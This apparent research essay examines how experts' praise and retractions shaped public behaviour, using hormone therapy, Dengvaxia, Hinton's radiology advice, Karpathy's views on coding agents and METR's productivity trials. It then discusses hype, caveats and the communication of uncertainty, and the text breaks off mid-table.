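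The case for using hormones to prevent disease rested mainly on observational studies, which compared women who took them with women who didn't. According to *Differences in Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use among Women in Germany*, randomised trials had not yet confirmed the benefits, and some experts kept advising caution. One reason for caution was that hormone users differed from other women in ways that affect health. Yang and Toriola (2024), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women*, found that women from well-off families had about twice the odds of taking hormones as women from poor ones. Wealthier people tend to have less heart disease, so the hormones could have looked protective even if they did nothing.

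Some of the praise also had commercial backing. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap* (Chew and Wu, 2017) describes how hormone manufacturers funded the work behind *Feminine Forever*, a popular 1966 book by the gynaecologist Robert Wilson. Later the drug company Wyeth had a contractor prepare review articles that stressed the benefits of hormone therapy, then offered authorship to prominent experts. Medical journals published more than 50 of these articles between 1998 and 2005.

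### What the 2002 trial found

The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either oestrogen with a progestogen or a placebo. NEJM Clinician reports that on 9 July 2002 the National Institutes of Health announced that this trial was ending early, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. Breast cancers had passed the trial's safety limit.

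For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, the trial found these differences from placebo:

| Outcome | Difference per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Heart attacks and other coronary events | 7 more |
| Strokes | 8 more |
| Blood clots in the lungs | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancers | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancers | 6 fewer |
| Hip fractures | 5 fewer |

On an index that combined the main harms and benefits, the hormones caused 19 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year. Over 5.2 years, that is about one extra event for every 100 women. The death rate was about the same in both groups. Cardiovascular disease of all kinds was 22 per cent more common with the hormones. That figure sounds far more alarming than the yearly numbers, though both are accurate.

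These risks were small for each woman, but they were serious because millions of healthy women were taking the treatment to stay healthy. The finding about prevention has largely held up. Yang and Toriola note that in 2022 an official US panel still recommended against using hormones to prevent chronic disease after menopause.

### Who stopped taking hormones?

Chew and Wu cite data showing that prescriptions for Prempro, the combined pill, fell by 66 per cent soon after the announcement, while those for Premarin, which contained only oestrogen, fell by 33 per cent. In two surveys, 56 and 63 per cent of users said they had stopped.

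Many women stopped taking the hormones without waiting for a doctor's advice. Among 175 women who stopped, about 41 per cent said they did so because of news reports, and about 20 per cent because a doctor recommended it. A larger study found that women were more likely to stop in areas where newspapers had printed more articles about the harms.

An earlier trial had much less effect. In 1998 researchers reported that hormones did not protect women who already had heart disease. Over the next three years, use of combined therapy in Marin County, California, fell 14 per cent, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. It fell 57 per cent in the years after the 2002 trial, which was much larger, tested healthy women and got far more publicity.

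The later view is that the reaction went too far, especially among younger women. In a longer follow-up of the trial, combined therapy caused an estimated 12 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year among those in their fifties and 38 among those in their seventies. For oestrogen alone, which a separate trial tested in women without a womb, the estimates were 19 fewer events in the younger group and 51 more in the older group, so with either treatment the oldest users had the strongest reason to stop.

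At first, the oldest users did stop most. Yang and Toriola's figures show the share of US women past menopause who were using hormone therapy:

| Survey years | Under 52 | 52 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 26.2% | 38.5% | 23.2% |
| 2003–04 | 20.0% | 21.8% | 9.5% |
| 2005–06 | 26.8% | 14.8% | 3.5% |
| 2009–10 | 8.9% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 2017–20 | 9.4% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Between the first two surveys in the table, use fell by 59 per cent among women aged 65 and over, 43 per cent among those aged 52 to 64, and 24 per cent among the youngest. The estimates for the youngest group are rough, but the declines were larger in the age groups at higher risk. Most of the overreaction seems to have come later, when use among younger women kept falling even after researchers had shown that their risks were lower.

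Women quitting the hormones can't explain most of that later decline. A woman who was 58 in 2018 had been 42 in 2002, so she had probably never taken them. The warning was now influencing women deciding whether to start, and the doctors advising them, rather than existing users.

The trial tested hormones as a way to prevent disease, but many people also seem to have applied its result to treating menopausal symptoms, which it was not designed to assess. A woman in her fifties with severe hot flushes might reasonably accept a risk of 12 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year so that she can sleep. A woman with no symptoms would benefit much less from taking the same risk.

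### Did the correction to the warning go too far?

According to The Medical Letter (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on hormone products in 2003. On 10 November 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would begin removing most of them. The boxes would no longer mention cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or dementia, but oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body would keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb's lining. The Medical Letter adds that the labels of those products will still mention possible heart and breast cancer risks.

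Much of the fall and recovery in hormone therapy prescribing came before the official label changed. Prescriptions dropped steeply in 2002, before the introduction of the boxed warnings that HHS partly blamed for the fall. They also began to recover before the warnings were removed. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026) describes records for 103,488 patients, in which the prescription rate rose from 18–28 per 1,000 in the years to 2024 to 61 per 1,000 in early 2026. Sarnak and Shen credit patient demand and media coverage, among other things, for the early part of the rise.

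The label change may have added to demand for oestrogen patches. By September the FDA was working with all six manufacturers to increase supply, according to *FDA reports increased demand, supply efforts for estradiol transdermal patches* (Clarke, 2026).

There is a good case for removing a warning that frightened women with severe symptoms and low risk. JoAnn Manson, one of the leaders of the Women's Health Initiative, said in OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) that without the boxed warning, people might pay more attention to how risks differ by age and health. FDA figures suggest that few women were using these drugs. In 2020, about 41 million US women were aged 45 to 64, but only about 2 million of roughly that age received a prescription.

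However, the HHS announcement went well beyond symptom relief. It said women who start hormones early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50 per cent and of Alzheimer's disease by 35 per cent. This is close to the promise of prevention that failed in 2002. The announcement also called the trial's increase in breast cancer statistically non-significant, but did not mention that breast cancers had passed the safety limit or that the index of harms and benefits was significantly worse with the hormones.

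Perrone (2025), in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, reports that some doctors thought the process behind the FDA's decision was flawed. Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, describes a long-term study that found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, blood clots or deaths among younger women, aged 45 to 59. But finding no extra harm doesn't show that a treatment halves the risk of disease.

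### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began a school programme to vaccinate children aged 9 to 14 with Dengvaxia, the first dengue vaccine, in the regions where dengue was most severe. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that nearly 850,000 children received it.

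Scientists had raised doubts before then. In trials by the manufacturer, Sanofi, vaccinated children aged two to five were later hospitalized with dengue more often than unvaccinated ones, and the company sought approval only for people aged nine and over. The dengue researcher Scott Halstead suspected that the danger came from never having had dengue rather than from being young. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine might act like a first infection.

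In November 2017 Sanofi announced an analysis that supported this view. The vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease, though it still protected those who had. This qualified the case for the vaccine, but most parents could not tell which group their child was in. The authorities suspended the programme. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television, describes how politicians took up the scare and how divisive or false reporting made it worse.

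Heidi Larson and colleagues surveyed confidence in vaccines in the Philippines in 2015 and again in 2018. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82 to 21 per cent. The questions were about vaccines in general, so the distrust had spread far beyond Dengvaxia.

The figures may overstate the collapse, because they count a move from "strongly agree" to plain agreement as a loss. Parents can also worry about the next vaccine while still believing that vaccines work. In a small survey of 110 parents and carers in Manila, 95.5 per cent still thought vaccines were protective, yet 36.4 per cent were hesitant about them (Migriño, Gayados and colleagues, 2020, *Factors affecting vaccine hesitancy among families with children 2 years old and younger*).

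Vaccination also fell after the scare. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of carers in Cavite province, attributes outbreaks of measles and polio to that fall. The scare probably contributed, but it was not the only problem. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* describes a health system with too few workers and difficulty supplying thousands of islands.

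Confidence had partly recovered by 2019 but was still below its 2015 level. A speaker quoted in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* said that distrust of Dengvaxia later reduced the use of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and neighbouring countries such as Malaysia. This effect is harder to establish, since people had many other reasons to hesitate over COVID-19 vaccines.

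### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Experts can also praise a technology through career advice. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software could learn to read medical images. But whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depended on factors such as radiologists' other work, regulation and the demand for scans, and he had no special expertise in those.

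Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Radiology Business's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 per cent after 2016, to 400 radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the average US radiologist's salary at $571,000 in 2025. These figures are strong evidence against the advice but weaker evidence about the prediction, because AI could become better than people at reading scans while the number of scans grew and radiologists spent more time on other work.

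Hinton qualified the statement in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction.

The advice may have affected students more than hospitals. In a 2019 survey of 322 Canadian medical students by Bo Gong and colleagues, about 68 per cent expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists. Roughly one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off. Cherry Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 British medical students, and 49 per cent said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

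Students don't always choose the careers they say they will, and many people besides Hinton were making similar predictions. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic was at college when Hinton gave the advice and went into medicine anyway. But a student who chose another specialty because of the advice would have gained little when Hinton qualified it nearly nine years later.

### How the cases differ

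| | Hormone therapy | Dengvaxia | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the reversal | Decades | 19 months | Nearly nine years |
| Reach of the reversal | Heavy news coverage | National political scandal | A newspaper feature and trade press |
| Who stopped | Users at first, then women who never started | The government, and parents offered other vaccines | Some students, by their own account |
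| Likely overreaction | Younger women with severe symptoms | Families who avoided vaccines unrelated to dengue | Students who gave up a career they wanted |
| Spread of distrust | To other hormone products | To vaccines in general | No clear evidence |

The reversals that frightened people reached the widest audience. Hinton's qualification changed very little because it gave nobody a reason to panic and most hospitals had never followed the advice. A warning that an agent might leak someone's email is less frightening than one about children's health, so it could easily reach fewer people than the praise did.

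What people can still do about a risk also matters. A woman worried about hormones could stop taking them, whereas a parent in the Philippines couldn't undo a vaccination but could refuse the next one, whatever disease it was for. This may help explain why the fear spread so far. An AI agent is somewhere in between, because its owner can remove it and revoke its access but can't recover a message it has already leaked.

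Distrust of hormone therapy also spread to products that the halted trial had not tested. Prescriptions for Premarin fell by a third while the separate trial of oestrogen alone was still running. Yet Chew and Wu report that prescriptions for low-dose hormones rose between 2003 and 2009, although nobody had shown that low doses were safer. Some Chinese users similarly moved from OpenClaw to local versions that they thought were safer. But most removals in China seem to have followed high bills and disappointing results, so we can learn little from them about how people respond when an expert retracts praise.

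### New evidence and evidence that was there all along

An expert who takes back praise because of new evidence may have been reasonable to give it. If the evidence was already available when they gave the praise, people have more reason to doubt the expert's other recommendations.

Experts took back their praise of hormone therapy mostly because of new evidence. Nobody could have known the result of the 2002 trial in advance, but doctors should have been able to see that observational studies might mislead them, and the 1998 trial was a warning about heart disease in particular. They had good reason to prescribe hormones for severe symptoms, but much less reason to promise healthy women protection from heart disease.

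Dengvaxia is a mixed case because Sanofi's 2017 analysis was new, but scientists had already raised the worry behind it. The health department could have told parents in 2016 that scientists disagreed about the risk to children who had never had dengue. Fewer parents might have agreed to the vaccine, but those who did would have had less reason to feel deceived.

Hinton relied mainly on old evidence when he qualified his prediction, since anyone could have found out in 2016 that radiologists do more than read images. Hospitals' slow adoption of AI was newer evidence, and it bears on the timing, which Hinton conceded he had got wrong.

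Karpathy's warning about OpenClaw was also based largely on risks that specialists already understood, and he had isolated his own agent before he posted. Researchers had known about prompt injection for years, but the exposed Moltbook database was new evidence.

This difference also affects how far distrust should spread. The database fault was a reason to avoid Moltbook until its creators fixed it, but it revealed little about other agents. Prompt injection can affect any agent that reads messages from strangers. Someone who responds to a warning about it by installing a rival agent with the same email access may still face most of the risk.

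## What is lost when experts expect too little?

Experts can also mislead people by being too pessimistic. Someone who hears from an expert that agents don't work may go without a useful one or fail to prepare for what other people can do with theirs. If they later find that agents work well, they may stop believing the expert's warnings about safety.

Karpathy publicly doubted AI agents in October 2025, but by the end of the year he had changed his mind about coding agents.

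### What Karpathy said in October 2025

Some industry leaders had set very high expectations. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called 2025 "the year of AI agents", according to Fortune (2025). In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published on 17 October, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he expected a "decade of agents" instead.

Karpathy replied that an agent should be like an employee or intern. People didn't give agents that kind of work, he said, "because they just don't work". He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He guessed, based on some 15 years in the field, that solving these problems would take about a decade. Moments earlier he had called early agents such as Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily.

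He also complained that agents kept misunderstanding the unusual design of nanochat, a small ChatGPT-like system of about 8,000 lines of code that he had just written. For example, they urged him to add a standard component he had deliberately left out. He called them "not net useful" for that project because he would have had to clean up their work. But he found them good at routine code, and they helped him rewrite one part in a programming language he knew less well.

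Some of the coverage made his view sound simpler than it was. Coacci (2025) reported the interview in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, under a headline saying that agents would take a decade "before they even work". The Information (2025) cited him in an article about technology leaders telling companies to lower their expectations. He did say "They just don't work", but a reader who saw only the headline wouldn't have known that he meant agents that could replace an employee, or that he used less capable ones every day.

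### What he withdrew and what he kept

On 26 December Karpathy posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, as *The guy who coined 'vibe coding' now says he's never felt more behind as a programmer* reports. A month later he said that he had written about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November and left the rest to agents, and that those shares had reversed in December. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". Fortune (2026) quotes him in March saying he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

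He had clearly withdrawn his claim that agents weren't worth using for his own serious programming. By March, according to Willison, Karpathy had built a system in which an agent ran hundreds of experiments to improve the training of nanochat, the project agents had been little help with in October.

Karpathy kept many of his criticisms. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in January he advised watching agents "like a hawk" when the code matters. He said their mistakes had become subtle errors of reasoning, and that they might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He also predicted a "slopacolypse", or flood of low-quality AI content. In February he still thought agents needed human direction, judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

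These posts were about programming, so Karpathy may still have expected it to take a decade to build an agent that could do an employee's whole job. That forecast already looks too slow for software, since the strongest agents can now often do more than a day's skilled work. But Wiblin overstates the change when he writes that Karpathy "completely reversed his view". The Decoder also reported in a headline that Karpathy had called agents "useless", when he had called them "not net useful" on one project.

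Karpathy's later summaries also vary. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he says the earlier tools "were helpful" but sometimes needed correcting, which is closer to his October view than "basically didn't work" is.

The technology may have changed shortly before Karpathy noticed. Willison dates the improvement to November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5. Karpathy noticed it in December, when he was on a break and had more time. *November Inflection* suggests that the Christmas holiday also gave other busy programmers time to notice. So an expert's judgement can go out of date before they have had time to test it again.

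### METR's 2025 trial

Careful measurements can go out of date too. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

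| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed about 48. The measured effect implies 71 minutes. Using AI was optional even when it was allowed, so they presumably chose it for some tasks where it slowed them down.

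The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The setting was also demanding for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and their developers already knew them very well. Becker and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that future models wouldn't speed up developers in the same setting.

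METR (2025) expected people to overgeneralise from the slowdown it had measured among developers using AI. It considered emphasising instead that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, because the evidence for this was stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere, but decided that this would give the slowdown too little attention. It thought many people would see only its main graph, so it put details such as the developers' experience and the size of the projects into the graph's title and subtitle.

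### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Neither result ruled out a slowdown, because the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

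METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four, which is 23 per cent across all ten. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5 per cent.

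METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting for one, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

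*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, the estimated overall speed-up rises from 6 per cent to 20 per cent. This gives a sense of how much selection might matter, but the paper does not present 20 per cent as a best guess.

Other methods give much larger figures. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken an engineer without AI. For the seven METR staff who ran those sessions, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit and expects the true gain to be substantially lower.

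In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Someone can make a polished chart in a tenth of the time, for example, even if the chart isn't worth much. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

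The respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different question, but it had already shown that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work. Most experienced developers who use current agents are probably faster with them, at least on suitable tasks, but none of these studies reliably measures how much faster.

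### How an old result stayed in use

METR called its 2025 finding "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting" (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Study on AI Coding Tools*), but people kept citing it after the tools had changed. On 4 March 2026, eight days after METR had said that developers were now probably faster, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026) opened its key points with the trial's 19 per cent slowdown. By October, Dubach had updated the article to date the trial to early 2025 and mention that METR's later estimates couldn't establish current gains, but the headline was unchanged.

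Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that news of the original study was "all over the place", and describes finding the February update only much later. As with retractions of praise, fewer people may have heard about the update than about the original claim.

People soon misquoted the follow-up in the other direction. In April, Bowley (2026) warned in *METR's developer productivity research* about posts claiming that METR had now found an 18 per cent productivity boost. Those posts used the estimate for the ten returning developers and left out METR's statement that the data were unreliable.

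A good trial takes months, and companies may release several better models in that time. People who wait for rigorous evidence therefore tend to rely on evidence about older tools, while impressions of the newest tools are often wrong. METR's first trial is still good evidence that developers can misjudge their own speed, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular agent will slow them down in late 2026.

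A date alone may not be enough, because people can use very different systems on the same day. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older, weaker model than many users would expect, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. He quoted Karpathy's observation that voice mode could fail very simple questions while OpenAI's top paid coding model spent an hour successfully restructuring an entire codebase.

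How well agents work also depends on the task. Karpathy thinks coding has improved especially fast partly because programs can be tested automatically, which lets a model practise and learn from the results. Nobody can automatically test an email for tact in the same way. So "agents work now" may be true of coding but a poor guide to how well they handle someone's correspondence.

### What people lose by waiting

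The clearest loss is the work an agent could have done. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of Karpathy's system to speed up Liquid, a program that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid processed web page templates 53 per cent faster. Karpathy says the main benefit for him is that he can take on projects that would not have been worth the effort before. Nobody notices projects that never start, so these losses attract less attention than a deleted inbox.

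For an individual, though, a short delay may do fairly little harm. An agent that saves four hours a week would save about 100 hours in six months. Someone who waits loses those hours but can start later with a better model, and may adapt quickly, as Karpathy did when he changed most of his working habits in a few weeks. People lose more if they never look again. Those who expect too little may also undervalue an agent when they try it, as people in Morabito and colleagues' experiment did after reading understated descriptions of a language model.

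Low expectations could also leave people unprepared. The coding models that Karpathy praised in April could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A company that believes agents don't work has little reason to prepare for attackers who use them, or to set rules for employees who connect their own agents. An owner might give an agent broad permissions because it seems incapable of doing much damage. METR worried that its slowdown result would be overgeneralised, partly because many of its researchers thought people weren't ready to handle highly capable AI safely.

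A critic who wrongly calls agents useless may lose credibility on safety too. Suppose a reader thinks an agent is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that a critic is equally likely to warn only about dangerous agents or about every agent. A warning from the critic then raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the agent is dangerous from 50 to 67 per cent. If the critic's earlier mistakes make the reader 90 per cent sure that the critic warns about every agent, the same warning raises the estimate only to 53 per cent.

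There is little direct evidence that this happens with AI agents, but false praise seems to have a similar effect. In a Hacker News discussion started by bigwheels (2026), a developer called Macha listed several generations of AI coding tools that they had found disappointing before early 2026. Macha understood why people ignored "it works now" when "they're hearing it for the sixth time". This is one person's comment, but it describes how people who have heard too many false claims can dismiss a true one.

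### A better agent can still be unsafe

Karpathy judged the capability of agents separately from their safety. In February 2026 he said he was wary of running OpenClaw, and within a week he wrote that coding agents basically worked. These views are compatible because a programmer can test an agent's code before using it and restore the old version if it fails, but leaked messages can't be made private again.

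A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes on each job and still cause more harm overall. If a new model halves the chance of a serious failure on each job and its owner responds by giving it five times as many jobs, the expected number of serious failures rises to two and a half times what it was. The owner may also check its work less. Karpathy said that after December he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent's code, and that he "started trusting the system more and more". His experience may well have justified that trust, but only for his code.

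Some improvements make agents safer. A model that understands instructions better should misread its owner less often, and may recognise more attacks. But the owner can't infer either from faster programming, and would need evidence about those particular failures.

### Is it better to be too cautious?

One reply is that underestimating an agent is less serious than overestimating it. Someone who waits six months can still install the agent, but a mailbox leak can't be undone and also exposes other people's messages.

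Suppose giving an agent access to email is worth $1,000 a year to the agent's owner. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would cost the owner $20,000 and other people $200,000. The owner's expected loss is $200 a year, so granting access looks worthwhile to them. The expected loss to everyone, including the owner, is $2,200 a year, more than twice the benefit. An owner who considers only their own interests will therefore take too much risk, even if their expectations are accurate.

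This is a strong argument for caution about access to email, but a much weaker one for avoiding agents altogether. The same owner could keep much of the benefit by letting the agent work on copies of files that contain nothing private. The argument also gives experts no reason to understate what agents can do, since the calculation requires accurate estimates of both the benefit and the risk.

Delay can also cause harm that nobody can reverse, or that falls on other people. After the hormone therapy warnings, some women with severe symptoms probably went years without a treatment that would have helped them. If a software company refuses to use agents that could find security flaws, its customers may suffer when an attacker finds those flaws first. Caution is most clearly the safer choice when waiting has few downsides and the possible harm is permanent, such as when someone is deciding whether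 to connect a new agent to their only mailbox.

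## How should experts speak about a promising but risky system?

When an expert finds an agent both remarkable and risky, staying silent isn't obviously safer than speaking publicly, because readers would then hear mostly from vendors and enthusiasts. But people disagree about how much enthusiasm is acceptable when most readers can't check the claims themselves.

### Hype as a breach of trust

The philosopher Kristen Intemann argues in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020) that hype need not involve a false statement. It exaggerates the benefits of something, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence doesn't support. One of Intemann's examples is news coverage of athletes who treated injuries with injections of platelet-rich plasma, a blood product. Most stories didn't claim that science supported the treatment, but they repeated the athletes'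 praise and left out how little evidence there was that it worked. A post about an AI agent could mislead in the same way by describing fifty successful jobs without mentioning that the author ran them on an isolated machine.

Intemann thinks hype gives people good reason to distrust a speaker even if nobody believes it, because it shows that the speaker will put an audience at risk for the sake of excitement. This claim is about when distrust is justified, not whether hype actually reduces trust. *Hype and public trust in science* (Master and Resnik, 2013) calls for more research on the second question.

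The same standard applies to warnings. Intemann uses "alarmism" for unjustified exaggeration of risks, and argues that how much evidence a claim needs depends on how much harm an error would do. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical leaking from plastic cages, had damaged the eggs of laboratory mice. There was little evidence that it harmed people, and industry representatives accused Hunt of alarmism. But manufacturers were using BPA in baby bottles, so a false alarm would arguably have done less harm than silence about a real danger.

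### Promise as a part of innovation

Defenders of bold promises consider them necessary for innovation. *Conspiracy theories as engines of connection for enriched public debates* describes them as a way for researchers to win funding, media coverage and public support when money is scarce. The science journalist Gemma Milne takes a middle position in *Promoting research is essential—but so is being honest about its limitations*, calling for "a more responsible form of hype".

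Intemann also accepts enthusiasm as a legitimate aim, but thinks the audience matters. Scientists applying for a grant can dwell on the promise of their work because expert reviewers can judge it, which the general public usually can't. On social media, researchers and people who have never used a command line may read the same post. Colleagues will assume the author took precautions, but other readers may not know that precautions exist, so the author should write for the less expert group.

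### Taking risks with other people's data

On a third view, adults are entitled to take risks with their own computers and money, and experts shouldn't talk down to them. This is a good reason not to hide an exciting product from the public. The same view also requires experts to describe the risks, since people can't make an informed choice about risks they don't know about.

The argument is weaker when the risk falls on someone else, such as the people whose messages are in a connected mailbox. Hype about medicines can hurt bystanders too. Intemann describes how political leaders promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 based on studies with fewer than forty patients each. People with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, who already depended on the drug, then faced shortages.

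Experts should also want more testing before calling an agent safe if its failures could harm other people. Suppose each job saves the owner $2 worth of time and a serious failure costs the owner $100. Using the agent pays off for the owner if it fails on fewer than one job in 50. If each failure also costs other people $400, it has to fail on fewer than one job in 250 to be worthwhile overall. Assuming that the jobs are alike and independent, an expert would need about 150 jobs in a row without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the first standard, and about 750 to meet the second. A weekend of testing can show that an agent is interesting, but rarely that it is safe with other people's data.

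Even before experts have run 750 jobs, they can recommend a setup that exposes nobody else's data, such as a test account full of invented messages. An agent with web access could still publish something about a stranger or interfere with somebody's booking, so the setup should limit what the agent can do online as well as what it can read.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost an expert trust?

Experts may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent to readers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could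 be somewhat higher or lower.

| Effect compared with a single figure | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 0.15 standard deviations lower | 0.55 lower |
| Trust in the people behind it | No clear change | 0.21 lower |

The ranges slightly reduced trust in the figures but did not detectably reduce trust in the people who produced them. Even on migration, where opinions are divided, people's prior attitudes didn't change how they responded to uncertainty. Some loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable, since readers have learned that it might be wrong.

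The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others that it was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people. It found that ranges around COVID-19 statistics may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source.

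People react differently to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as dishonest and incompetent.

An expert who has tested an agent would probably do better to say "it finished 33 of 40 jobs" than "it sometimes makes mistakes". But these experiments used statistics, mostly official ones, and readers may respond differently to a famous researcher's opinion of a product. Numbers also need some explanation. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a figure, and people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. The word "estimated" was even less effective, because on its own it didn't make readers aware of any uncertainty.

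### Do careful posts travel less far?

Experts may also leave out caveats because they fear that nobody will share a cautious post. The closest evidence comes from health news, where researchers can compare a scientific paper with the press release about it and the stories that follow.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, studied 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the related news stories did so too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. Exaggeration brought little extra coverage, though. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 per cent led to at least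 one story, against 50 per cent of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with an advantage of as much as 22 percentage points.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) then added 534 press releases from scientific journals. In this larger set, 48 per cent of press releases that gave advice with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 56 per cent of those that gave advice without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 29 press releases had such a caveat.

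Neither study could show what would have happened if the same press release had been more careful. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that tested this with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers suggested adding a sentence on whether the research being publicised could show cause and effect, unless the draft already had one. The press offices could refuse.

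| Outcome | Sentence suggested | Not suggested | Sentence present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
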